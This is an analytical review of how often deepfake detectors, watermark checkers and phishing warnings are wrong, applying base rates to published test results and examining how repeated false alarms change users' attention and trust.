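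Detectors do worse on images from new generators until developers add such images to the training data. BitMind's November 2025 detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a later test of images from generators it had not been trained on. The April 2026 version, whose training included images from those families of generators, reached 0.90. On another test, the April version separated the output of 18 of 21 generators from real images almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.86 on one called Hourglass, which produces pixels directly instead of decoding a compressed version of the image. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step, but it easily detected images from some other generators that lack that step.

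### A hard test with 21 real images

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 models on 100 images they had chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. The fakes included face swaps, stills from AI video and photographs edited with a phone's AI features. Of the 100 images, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The models were five commercial detectors, 24 open detectors and seven general-purpose AI models that accept images. They counted any score above 0.5 as a flag.

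With this mix, a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate. Only three of the 36 models did better, and one of those flagged 19 of the 21 real images as fake. The table shows the five commercial detectors, three of the general-purpose models, and DRCT, the open detector with the highest AUC.

| Model | AUC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 |
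| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.79 | 35% | 0 |
| Gemini | 0.70 | 52% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.47 | 90% | 21 |
| DRCT | 0.87 | 35% | 2 |

Hive and Reality Defender are about equally good at ranking fakes above genuine images, but at a threshold of 0.5 Reality Defender caught 84% of the fakes and Hive caught 30%. Hive would catch more only at a lower threshold, and at its recommended threshold of 0.9 it would catch at most 30%. A high threshold may suit a platform that checks millions of mostly genuine uploads, but for someone who already suspects a picture, it makes a clean result weak evidence that the picture is genuine.

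In this test, 97% of Reality Defender's flags were correct, largely because most of the images were fake. If only 1% of the images were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same (83.5% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity), about 8% of its flags would be correct, by Bayes' theorem. At 5.9%, the share of deepfakes that Livernoche and colleagues found among Canadian election images, about 35% of its flags would be correct.

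If 1% of images were fake, only about 6.5% of Neural Defend's flags would be correct. Reality Defender's share would be slightly higher because it flagged one fewer real image, even though Neural Defend ranked first. Deshmukh and colleagues write that only these two detectors could plausibly be trusted without human review, which is hard to accept where fakes are rare.

The researchers ranked the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to whether an image is fake. A program that calls everything fake gets 0, even when most of the images are fake and its accuracy is therefore high. But the coefficient still depends on the share of images that are fake. Reality Defender's was 0.65 in this test and would be 0.24 with the same error rates if 1% of the images were fake.

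The small sample is a larger problem, because 21 real images are too few to estimate false-positive rates precisely. Hive, TruthScan and Sightengine flagged none of them, but by the zero-error formula used for text detectors, their true false-positive rates could be as high as 13%. Reality Defender flagged two, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 30% for its false-positive rate. At a 1% base rate, between 3% and 41% of its flags could be correct. The real images were also selfies, portraits and casual snapshots, so they provide little evidence about news photographs.

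### Political deepfakes

In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested commercial detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, most of them about US politics. Some were genuine items that people had called fake. Users submit many such items to detectors, since people tend to check what they already doubt.

The paper doesn't report false-positive rates. Its "false acceptance rate" (FAR) is the miss rate, the share of fakes that a tool accepted as real. A model that labeled everything fake had a FAR of 0%, which makes sense only if FAR counts misses. But the paper twice treats FAR as a false-positive rate, when it credits Incode, a face-verification tool, with few false positives and when it says that Hive tends to label real videos as fake.

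The number of false alarms is the total number of errors minus the number of missed fakes. Calculating it requires the number of real and fake items, which the paper also reports inconsistently. The text gives 214 fake and 18 real images, but the always-fake model was 86.2% accurate, which implies 200 fake and 32 real. The same check gives 141 fake and 32 real videos. AI or Not, a detection website, made 25 errors on the 232 images and missed 24 fakes, so it must have flagged one real image. The table applies this calculation to six image tools and two video tools. Two of the image tools apparently returned no result for one image.

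| Tool | AUC | Fakes missed | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 0.96 | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| Is It AI, images | 0.96 | 12% | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not, images | 0.95 | 12% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive, images | 0.94 | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Winston, images | 0.86 | 43.5% | 2 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector, images | 0.69 | 58.5% | 0 of 32 |
| AI or Not, videos | 0.59 | 17% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive, videos | 0.78 | 66% | 3 of 32 |

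Reality Defender was the most accurate image tool, at 93.5%, but it also flagged the most real images. At a 1% base rate, about 7% of its flags would be correct, compared with 22% of AI or Not's. Reality Defender flagged only three more real images than AI or Not, a difference that could easily be chance. But it flagged about one real image in ten in both this test and the 2026 one, so its false alarm rate for images like these is unlikely to be as low as 1%.

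The video results were much worse. AI or Not flagged 83% of the fake videos and 59% of the real ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a video was fake by only 1.4. Hive flagged few real videos but missed two thirds of the fakes. None of the three commercial video tools was as accurate as calling every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time.

Accuracy can be misleading on a collection like this. Incode rejected any image without a large enough face and was 91% accurate on the rest, but its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. When most of the remaining images are fake, a tool can reach 91% accuracy by flagging nearly all of them.

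Some of the misses are debatable. Lin and colleagues counted memes and ordinary Photoshop edits as fake, so a tool that correctly found no AI in an edited photograph could still be marked wrong. They labelled mixed items, such as a genuine news report that shows a deepfake, by what the whole item was meant to communicate, which a detector can't judge from the pixels alone. The tests covered websites and programming interfaces, so they don't establish error rates for browser extensions or for detectors built into phones.

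### An older benchmark and what has changed since

Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on suspicious items from 2024 that people had submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, or had flagged on X. The AUCs of open detectors were about half what they had been on the academic datasets their developers had used. Commercial tools, in versions from December 2024, did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

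The paper gives the precision of the best commercial tools but doesn't name them. Readers can estimate the tools' false-positive rates from their precision and the number of real and fake items.

| Medium | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 71% | About 1% | About 40% |
| Audio | 84% | About 7% | About 11% |
| Video | 77% | About 21% | About 4% |

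The image estimate is sensitive to rounding, because the published precision of 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. But the test included 767 real images, so it gives much better evidence about false alarms than the later tests do. The audio result is probably too favourable, because the test partly measured whether commercial detectors agreed with one another. When a recording's source didn't show whether it was real or fake, the researchers labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

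Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's April 2026 detector on the same images and on 814 of the videos. Its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.82 for video, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial tools of 2024. They call the image result a tie. With its threshold set to allow only 1% false positives, the detector caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos. The earlier test didn't report this measure.

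At its default threshold, the video detector caught 58% of the fakes and flagged 14% of the real clips. If 1% of clips were fake, about 4% of the clips it flagged would be fake. The stricter threshold would raise that to 19%, but the detector would miss three quarters of the fakes. No threshold makes both this detector's flags and its clean results reliable for video of this kind.

Miyachi and Uys were testing their own company's product, although they did publish these unflattering figures. They also tested it on fakes made more than two months after the detector was finished, many by contestants who earn rewards for fooling detectors. The detector flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. That suggests it doesn't become useless within a few months, but the collection had no genuine items, so the test couldn't measure whether false alarms increased.

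### Voice detectors and the equal error rate

Researchers usually summarise a voice detector's performance with its equal error rate, which is the false-positive rate at the threshold where it equals the miss rate. *SoK*, a survey of deepfake datasets by Layton, Tucker and colleagues, found that about 90% of the speech datasets used this measure, half of them with no other.

The equal error rate describes a detector at one threshold, which may not be the one a customer uses. Layton and colleagues retrained the detector that had the best published result on ASVspoof 2021, a standard test. Its equal error rate was 4.1%, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it caught 99.9% of fakes and flagged 26.9% of real speech as fake. A much simpler detector had an equal error rate of 25.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught about 45% of fakes and flagged 8.8% of real speech.

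The researchers then imagined a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, of which about four use a fake voice. They took that base rate, 1 in 1,074, from figures on call-centre fraud. The better-ranked detector would catch all four fake calls but also flag 1,182 real ones, so about 1 flag in 300 would be correct. The simpler detector would catch two and flag about 387 real calls, so about 1 flag in 200 would be correct. (The paper gives 38 false alarms for the simpler detector, which doesn't match its 8.8% false-alarm rate.) A larger share of the simpler detector's flags would be correct, even though its equal error rate is far worse and it would miss half the fake calls.

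Setting the better detector to the threshold where its two error rates are equal would help, but not enough. It would miss 4.1% of deepfakes and wrongly flag 4.1% of genuine media, and only about 1 flag in 47 would be correct.

This doesn't show up in the test set because about 97% of its recordings are fake. At that proportion, more than 99% of the better detector's flags are correct, and even if only half the recordings were fake, 79% would be. Layton and colleagues write that researchers using speech deepfake datasets have "to find hay in a needlestack", whereas in datasets for network intrusion, the field Axelsson wrote about, attacks are usually the minority.

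Training a detector mostly on fakes may also cause false alarms. When trained on the original data, which was 90% fake, a detector called RawNet2 flagged 54% of almost 150,000 recordings of real speech as fake. After the researchers added enough real speech to the training data to bring the fake share down to 25%, it flagged 0.09%. Part of that improvement probably came from familiarity, because some of the test speech came from the same collection of audiobook recordings as the added speech. Adding real speech also made the detectors worse at recognising fakes.

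Background sound and radio transmission also make detectors less reliable. Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained open voice detectors on recordings from 2024, the miss rate was 26 percentage points higher for clips with background music than for clips without it. Someone could therefore add music to make a fake voice harder to detect. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes similar problems reported by a group of experts who help journalists check suspected deepfakes. Loud music obscured the evidence in a recording said to be of Georgia's president, and overlapping voices did the same in a purported phone call with an Indian politician. Detectors also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech in their training data.

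### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark checker has an easier task because it tests for a signal that a generator added on purpose, so its designer can choose the false-positive rate almost directly. Suppose a generator hides a secret string of 40 bits in every image, and the checker reports a watermark if at least 36 of them match, which allows for some damage to the image. If an unmarked image matches each bit by chance half the time, the probability of a false alarm is about one in 11 million. Real watermarks are more complicated, and the bits in a real image may not behave like coin flips, but designers can still keep false alarms very rare by setting a strict threshold.

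Finding no watermark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Deshmukh and colleagues note that watermarks such as Google's SynthID depend on companies choosing to use them, and can't help with unmarked content. Suppose 30% of the fakes a person might encounter carry a watermark that a checker can still read. Finding no watermark then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 0.7. If the picture had a 50% chance of being fake before the check, it still has a 41% chance afterward.

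With Content Credentials, a camera, generator or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and signs it cryptographically so that software can detect later changes. A valid signature from a trusted camera can support a claim that a photograph is genuine, which neither a watermark checker nor an ordinary detector can do. But the record is easy to lose. According to anlen and Wojciak, social networks often re-encode uploaded files and their metadata, so a missing record is normal for a genuine photograph that has been shared online.

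That kind of positive evidence would have helped in a case from Ghana, where a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. Experts concluded the video was authentic, but anlen and Wojciak say they had difficulty demonstrating it, because proving that nobody manipulated a recording is harder than finding signs that somebody did.

A positive result from a watermark checker shows that a particular company's system produced or processed the file, not that the picture is deceptive. If someone uses a marked tool to remove a passer-by from a holiday photograph, the checker may find the same watermark as in an invented scene. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could also run it through such a tool. Lin and colleagues worry that people will make the opposite mistake and trust a post because it has no label.

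Since August, California has required large AI providers to offer free public detection tools. Each tool has to recognise content from its provider's own systems, which a watermark reader can do without judging anyone else's output. A person with a suspicious clip may therefore have to upload it to several companies' tools. If each tool only reads watermarks, this adds almost no risk of a false alarm, unlike running an essay through five text detectors. Even if no tool finds a watermark, the clip could have come from a smaller provider, from a model that someone runs on their own computer, or from a large provider whose watermark didn't survive.

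## Phishing and scam warnings and how repetition weakens them

People usually choose to run an essay or a video through a detector, but phishing detectors check messages automatically, so their warnings reach people who didn't ask for them, often repeatedly. Some of those warnings are false, and people tend to pay less attention even to correct ones each time they appear.

### From the mail server to the browser

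Phishing emails have to get past several layers of protection. The email provider silently blocks the most obvious ones and moves others to the spam folder, where the recipient can still find them. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* that when a message is less clearly phishing, most systems deliver it with a warning and let the recipient decide. The warning may be a banner above the message or a notice beside the suspicious link. If the recipient opens the link anyway, the browser may show a full-page warning.

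In the earlier example, filtering cut phishing from 5% of the emails sent to 0.05% of those delivered. The table below shows how each layer of filtering contributes to that drop in one person's invented year of email, leaving aside ordinary spam. Of the 20,000 messages sent to this person, 1,000 are phishing. The provider silently blocks 900 of those. The spam filter then catches 90 of the remaining 100, along with 19 real messages.

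| Stage | Phishing messages | Real messages | Phishing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the person | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| After silent blocking | 100 | 19,000 | 0.5% |
| After the spam filter | 10 | 18,981 | 0.05% |

Suppose another detector decides which delivered messages get a banner, and it catches 80% of phishing and wrongly flags 0.5% of real messages. It flags 8 phishing messages and 95 real ones, so the person sees about 12 false banners for every correct one. The banners look unreliable mainly because the earlier filters have already removed most of the phishing. If the provider had run the same detector on all 20,000 messages, it would have flagged 800 phishing messages and 95 real ones, and 89% of its flags would have been right.

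The true ratio could easily be worse. The ten phishing messages that reach the inbox have already passed two filters, so they probably lack the usual signs of phishing. If the banner detector relies on the same signs and catches only four of them, the person sees 24 false banners for every correct one.

A company can also raise the base rate by checking fewer genuine messages, as Google's Scam Detection does by skipping messages from the user's contacts. If nine in ten genuine texts come from contacts and scams almost never do, this cuts false warnings by about 90% and loses few correct ones. But the tool then can't catch a scammer who has taken over a contact's account.

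Full-page browser warnings need a far lower false-positive rate than email banners because people open so many harmless pages. Suppose the same person opens 50,000 web pages a year, and two of them are phishing pages that the browser catches. For 95% of the warnings to be right, the browser can wrongly flag no more than one page in about 475,000, or one false warning every nine or ten years.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how Chrome and Firefox checked addresses against Google's Safe Browsing list of known bad sites. The browser kept a copy of the list on the device, and when an address matched, it asked Google whether the site was still listed before showing a warning. Akhawe and Felt call the false-positive rate negligible, although they don't give a figure. The browsers let people continue past a warning because the list occasionally included a harmless site.

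Lists of known phishing sites miss new ones. Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, note that sites built to evade detection can stay online for hours or days before anti-phishing tools find them. Some companies have tried small models that judge pages on the user's device without a list, but Saha Roy and colleagues report that these tend to do significantly worse than list-based systems.

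### Applying a detector's error rate to an inbox

Even specialists sometimes apply a phishing detector's false-positive rate to the wrong group of messages. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) cite a best-case rate of 1.35% for a detector called CANTINA+. They estimate that 269 billion emails are sent worldwide each day, that one in 2,000 is phishing, and that the detector would therefore produce over 1.8 million false positives a day. That total is 1.35% of the phishing emails, but a false-positive rate applies to legitimate ones.

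That figure is 1.35% of the roughly 135 million phishing emails, but a phishing email can't be a false positive. The same rate applied to the genuine emails gives about 3.6 billion false positives a day. Even if the detector caught every phishing email, it would raise about 27 false alarms for each correct one.

The table below applies several false-positive rates to the invented inbox, for a detector that catches 8 of the 10 delivered phishing messages.

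| False-positive rate | False warnings a year | False warnings per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | 256 | 32 |
| 0.5% | 95 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.2 |

If the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of real messages, the person would see about five false warnings a week. Most warnings would be right only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about one real message in 2,400.

Tests that contain only phishing sites can't measure the false-alarm rate. Saha Roy and colleagues built PhishXplain, which uses a small language model to explain why a site is dangerous, and ran it on 7,091 live phishing sites over a month. It produced a warning for 94% of them, and its explanations were 96% correct. PhishXplain runs only after another tool has flagged a site, so these figures are not detection rates. The test also included no genuine sites, so it doesn't show what the model would write about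 a harmless page flagged by mistake.

### Habituation and learned distrust

A person who stops heeding a warning because it has often been wrong has learned to distrust it. Habituation is a weaker response to something simply because it has appeared before, and it can happen even when every warning has been correct. A habituated person may still believe the warning but barely look at it.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain habituation with a theory from the 1970s. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a later warning matches the model, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. The theory predicts that attention partly recovers after a break, as the model fades, and falls more slowly if the warning's appearance keeps changing. If people ignore warnings because they have learned to distrust the tool, there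 is much less reason to expect either effect, since a day's break or a new background colour doesn't improve the tool's track record.

People habituate to warnings quickly. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study that found a "dramatic drop" in activity in visual processing areas after only the second exposure to a warning, with further declines after that. Habituation can also make people miss new information. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment in which participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

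Vance and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings by scanning the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive weekdays while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day, participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. Some of the software pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

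People's eyes settled on a picture an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the decline. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Each time a warning reappeared on the same day, people's eyes settled on it about 0.31 fewer times if its appearance stayed the same and about 0.20 fewer times if it changed. Changing the warnings did not increase the overnight recovery in attention. The experiment had few participants, who saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, so it is better evidence that attention fades than of how fast it would fade in an inbox.

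### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

To find out whether habituation changes behaviour, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data.

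At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with one of those four permissions. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Changing the appearance therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline.

Participants saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, far fewer than in the scanner. Their odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times higher after a break of at least a day, although this result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The person in the invented inbox would see about two banners a week, and so might habituate more slowly than the students did.

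Habituation may not explain all of the decline in this experiment. Almost two thirds of the 7,248 warnings listed only harmless permissions, so students may have learned that the warnings usually didn't matter. Those who installed a forbidden app also suffered no visible harm, because all the apps were safe. But both groups had these experiences, and the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end is therefore good evidence that the warning's appearance mattered, as we would expect from habituation.

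The warnings were also about app permissions, and the students had agreed to install three apps a day, whereas someone who sees a phishing warning can often close the message. The decline may therefore be a different size for phishing warnings, even if the mechanism is the same.

### What people do with browser warnings

Security specialists have long claimed that people ignore warnings altogether. Akhawe and Felt quote a well-known version by Felten and McGraw, that a user given a choice between dancing pigs and security "will pick dancing pigs every time". Laboratory studies seemed to support this. In several, more than half of the participants clicked through browser warnings, and sometimes nearly all did. But in one study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

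Akhawe and Felt instead studied how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in their own Chrome and Firefox browsers in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

At least four in five phishing warnings stopped people from continuing, so the claim that people ignore all warnings is wrong. The participants had agreed to share their data and may have been less cautious than average, in which case the true click-through rates would be lower.

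SSL warnings are different because false alarms are common. They appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, which can happen because an attacker has intercepted the connection but often happens because someone has set up the server badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning for this second reason. They couldn't tell which SSL warnings in their own data were false, so Chrome's 70% probably includes some people who were right to continue.

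Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the SSL warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. The same behaviour would give a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let people click through on some sensitive sites, including PayPal and Twitter. This removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed from the count, and could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

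Some of the SSL data look like habituation. The most common error in Chrome made up 56% of SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which made up 18%, 57% of the time. People also dismissed the common error faster. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue, but learned distrust would also fit. The common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so regular visitors could have learned that it was harmless there.

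In a later study, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had met while browsing. People gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings, depending on the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Harbach, in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, used 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop Chrome installations and found that people responded differently to different permission prompts, most often ignoring or dismissing requests for their location or to send notifications.

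A survey is a weak test for habituation, because people may not notice that their attention has faded. But the rarity of full-page phishing warnings also suggests that habituation matters less for them. In Akhawe and Felt's data, the Chrome installations that showed any phishing warnings averaged fewer than two in about a month. The students in the field experiment saw more than twice that many permission warnings every day.

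### Moving the warning to the link

Petelka and colleagues tested whether a phishing warning works better beside the suspicious link than in a banner at the top of the email. They asked 701 people recruited online to go through ten emails and report whether the links worked. Three contained a phishing link. The researchers assigned each person to one of seven groups and recorded how many phishing links that person followed.

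| Warning | Phishing links followed |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, appears on hovering | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.6% |
| Full-page browser warning | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, appears on hovering, original link disabled | 8.7% |

Among the warnings placed beside the link, disabling the original link made the biggest difference. People had to click the real web address shown in the warning to continue. People who saw the banner hovered over more links and spent longer over the phishing links, apparently looking for the problem, but still followed 44% of them.

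Disabling the link may work better because people see the real address before they decide, rather than because clicking elsewhere takes extra effort. In the browser data, Chrome's phishing warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. About 85% of people who made the first two clicks needed to pass Firefox's SSL warning also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary.

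There is less evidence on delays. Petelka and colleagues describe a study by Volkamer and colleagues in which a warning appeared beside the link and the link stayed inactive for a short time. The combination helped people identify phishing addresses, but the researchers compared it only with no warning, so they couldn't tell how much the delay helped. Cau and colleagues also suggest delays because people who reported more mental effort clicked less often, but this is only a correlation, and their experiment didn't include a delay.

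The seven-group trial probably exaggerates the effect of the browser warning. Participants were asked to report whether links worked, and they could do that from a full-page warning without going further. Each person also saw at most three warnings in one sitting, so the trial can't show whether the best design would still work after a month.

In this trial, people in the different groups clicked genuine links about equally often, so the warnings didn't make them avoid links in general. But all the warnings were correct, whereas in the invented inbox most warnings would be on genuine links.

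### Explaining the danger

Cau and colleagues did include a false warning in their trial of explanations. Their data came from 750 people, 150 for each of five versions of the warning. Participants tried out what they believed was a new email program containing 14 emails, two of which were phishing. Clicking a phishing link brought up a warning with an explanation, and so did clicking a link in one of the 12 genuine emails. The table compares the mix of emails and warnings in the two trials with that in the invented inbox.

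| Setting | Phishing share of emails | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Petelka and colleagues | 30% | 0% |
| Cau and colleagues | 14% | 33% if a person saw all three |
| Invented inbox | 0.05% | 92% |

Experts wrote one version of the explanations, and two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote two versions each. One of each model's versions pointed to a suspicious feature, such as a misleading web address, and the other gave counterfactuals, which described what would have made the email safe.

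| Type of explanation | Continued past a correct warning | Continued past the false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

A smaller share of people continued past the false warning when it came with a counterfactual explanation. The researchers write in their abstract that these explanations "diminished false-positive rates", but the explanations couldn't have done so, because the researchers chose in advance which genuine email would trigger a warning. They also say that a higher share is better in this case, since the email was genuine. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so the trial gives no good reason to prefer counterfactuals where false alarms are common.

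People obeyed the false warning about as often as the correct ones, 86% to 90% of the time compared with 88% to 89%. The explanations persuaded people to stop but hardly helped them tell a false alarm from a real one. This conclusion is tentative because the trial included only one false warning.

One reason may be that a language model can write a plausible explanation for a mistake. The explanation for the genuine email was that a link's text didn't match its destination, which is true of any link that reads "click here". The researchers rejected Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the study because they couldn't get either model to explain why this email was dangerous. In a consumer product, refusing to explain might have been the better response because the email was genuine.

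The trial can't show whether explanations reduce clicks on phishing links, because every warning included an explanation. Cau and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues found that they did when the warning appeared after people had opened the email. The group that saw expert-written warnings also came from that experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between it and the new groups.

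People's opinions of the warnings did not predict their behaviour well. They rated Llama's explanations as easier to understand than the experts', but those who read Llama's feature-based version continued past 14.6% of the correct warnings, the highest share of any group. The share for Claude's version was 7.5%, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Explanations may also help people spot phishing that detectors miss. Saha Roy and colleagues showed 75 people PhishXplain's warnings, which include explanations, and another 75 the standard browser warning. Both groups then judged websites that had no warning. The people who had seen explanations identified phishing sites more accurately, especially if they had known little about security.

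If a warning stops people equally often whether it is right or wrong, the genuine and phishing links it keeps them from following will be in the same ratio as the links it flags. In the invented inbox, that is about 12 genuine links for every phishing link, assuming the person would otherwise have been equally likely to follow either kind. By the cost rule from earlier, the warning is still justified if following a phishing link is more than about 12 times as bad as abandoning a genuine one. That is plausible when the phishing page could empty a bank account and the genuine links lead to newsletters, but less plausible when one of the genuine links is the bank's own fraud alert.

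## How false alarms and misses change what users do

In most trials of phishing warnings, people see only a few warnings. Someone who uses the same tool for months learns how often it is wrong, which can change both their compliance and their reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm, for example by leaving a flagged email alone. Reliance means taking no precaution when there is no alarm, for example by clicking links in unflagged emails without checking them.

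### Which errors affect which behaviour

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, argued in the early 2000s that false alarms should reduce only compliance, meaning users' willingness to act on an alarm, and that misses should reduce only reliance, meaning their willingness to trust the tool when it gives no alarm. Users have less reason to act on alarms if many are wrong, and less reason to trust the absence of an alarm if the tool misses many targets.

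Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 trials. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. A quarter of the students had no alarm, and the rest each had one of three kinds of alarm.

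| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response time when the alarm was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm sounded) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as quickly as students with the perfect one, but they were worse at following the target, presumably because they spent more time watching the gauge.

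False alarms damaged both behaviours. Students who got many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect alarm system. They were also worse at following the target before any alarm had sounded, even though silence always meant for them that the gauge was fine.

Some of the delay came from checking the gauge, which was reasonable because 44% of this group's alarms were false. But students with no alarm responded in about half the time and were better at telling real failures from normal readings. The alarm therefore did more harm than good, even though it went off for every failure.

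It is less clear that the students were wrong to keep watching the gauge. An alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they may have been getting ready to check the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because preparation should have made the students' decisions faster. They also suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so come to distrust the whole system.

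### A test with less extreme alarms

Each imperfect alarm in that experiment made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler suggested in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that this might explain why false alarms had a broader effect than misses, and tested the idea on 60 students. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, they saw a red cue if an imperfect detector had found a 3 and a green cue if it hadn't. For two groups, 90% of green cues were correct, while red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. For the other two groups, the researchers swapped the rates for red and green.

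The asymmetry remained. Making green cues less accurate had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students gave no weight to green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. The result also counts against the idea that false alarms matter more because they are easier to notice, since both cues were equally visible and students learned after every grid whether they had been right. But each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

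The students also used the cues too little. In the two groups with the more accurate cues, students would have been right about 92% of the time if they had always followed the cue. Although they could also see the grid, their measured ability to tell the two kinds of grid apart corresponds to at most about 88% correct.

### Phishing detectors

Users of phishing tools, unlike users of these alarms, often can't tell whether the tool was right. *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021) reports that the type of error a security tool makes and the way people learn how reliable it is both affect trust and performance.

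In one online experiment, 510 people sorted 20 emails into phishing and legitimate, with advice from a simulated detector. The detector was right about either 60% or 90% of the emails, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Participants were told the detector's accuracy as a percentage or got feedback during the task.

When people sorted emails with a detector's help, they agreed with it less often if its errors were false alarms than if they were misses, which was sometimes an advantage. When the detector was right only 60% of the time and its errors were misses, people agreed with it too often, though feedback reduced this. The type of error alone had no effect on how accurately people sorted the emails, but feedback and a more reliable detector both improved accuracy.

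The researchers concluded that an unreliable phishing detector should err towards false alarms, whereas Dixon and colleagues found false alarms more harmful. One likely reason is that Dixon's students could read the gauge themselves and learned after each trial whether they were right. A person who accepts a "clean" verdict on a phishing email may learn of the mistake only when money disappears. However, an experiment with 20 emails can't show how people would respond after months of false warning banners.

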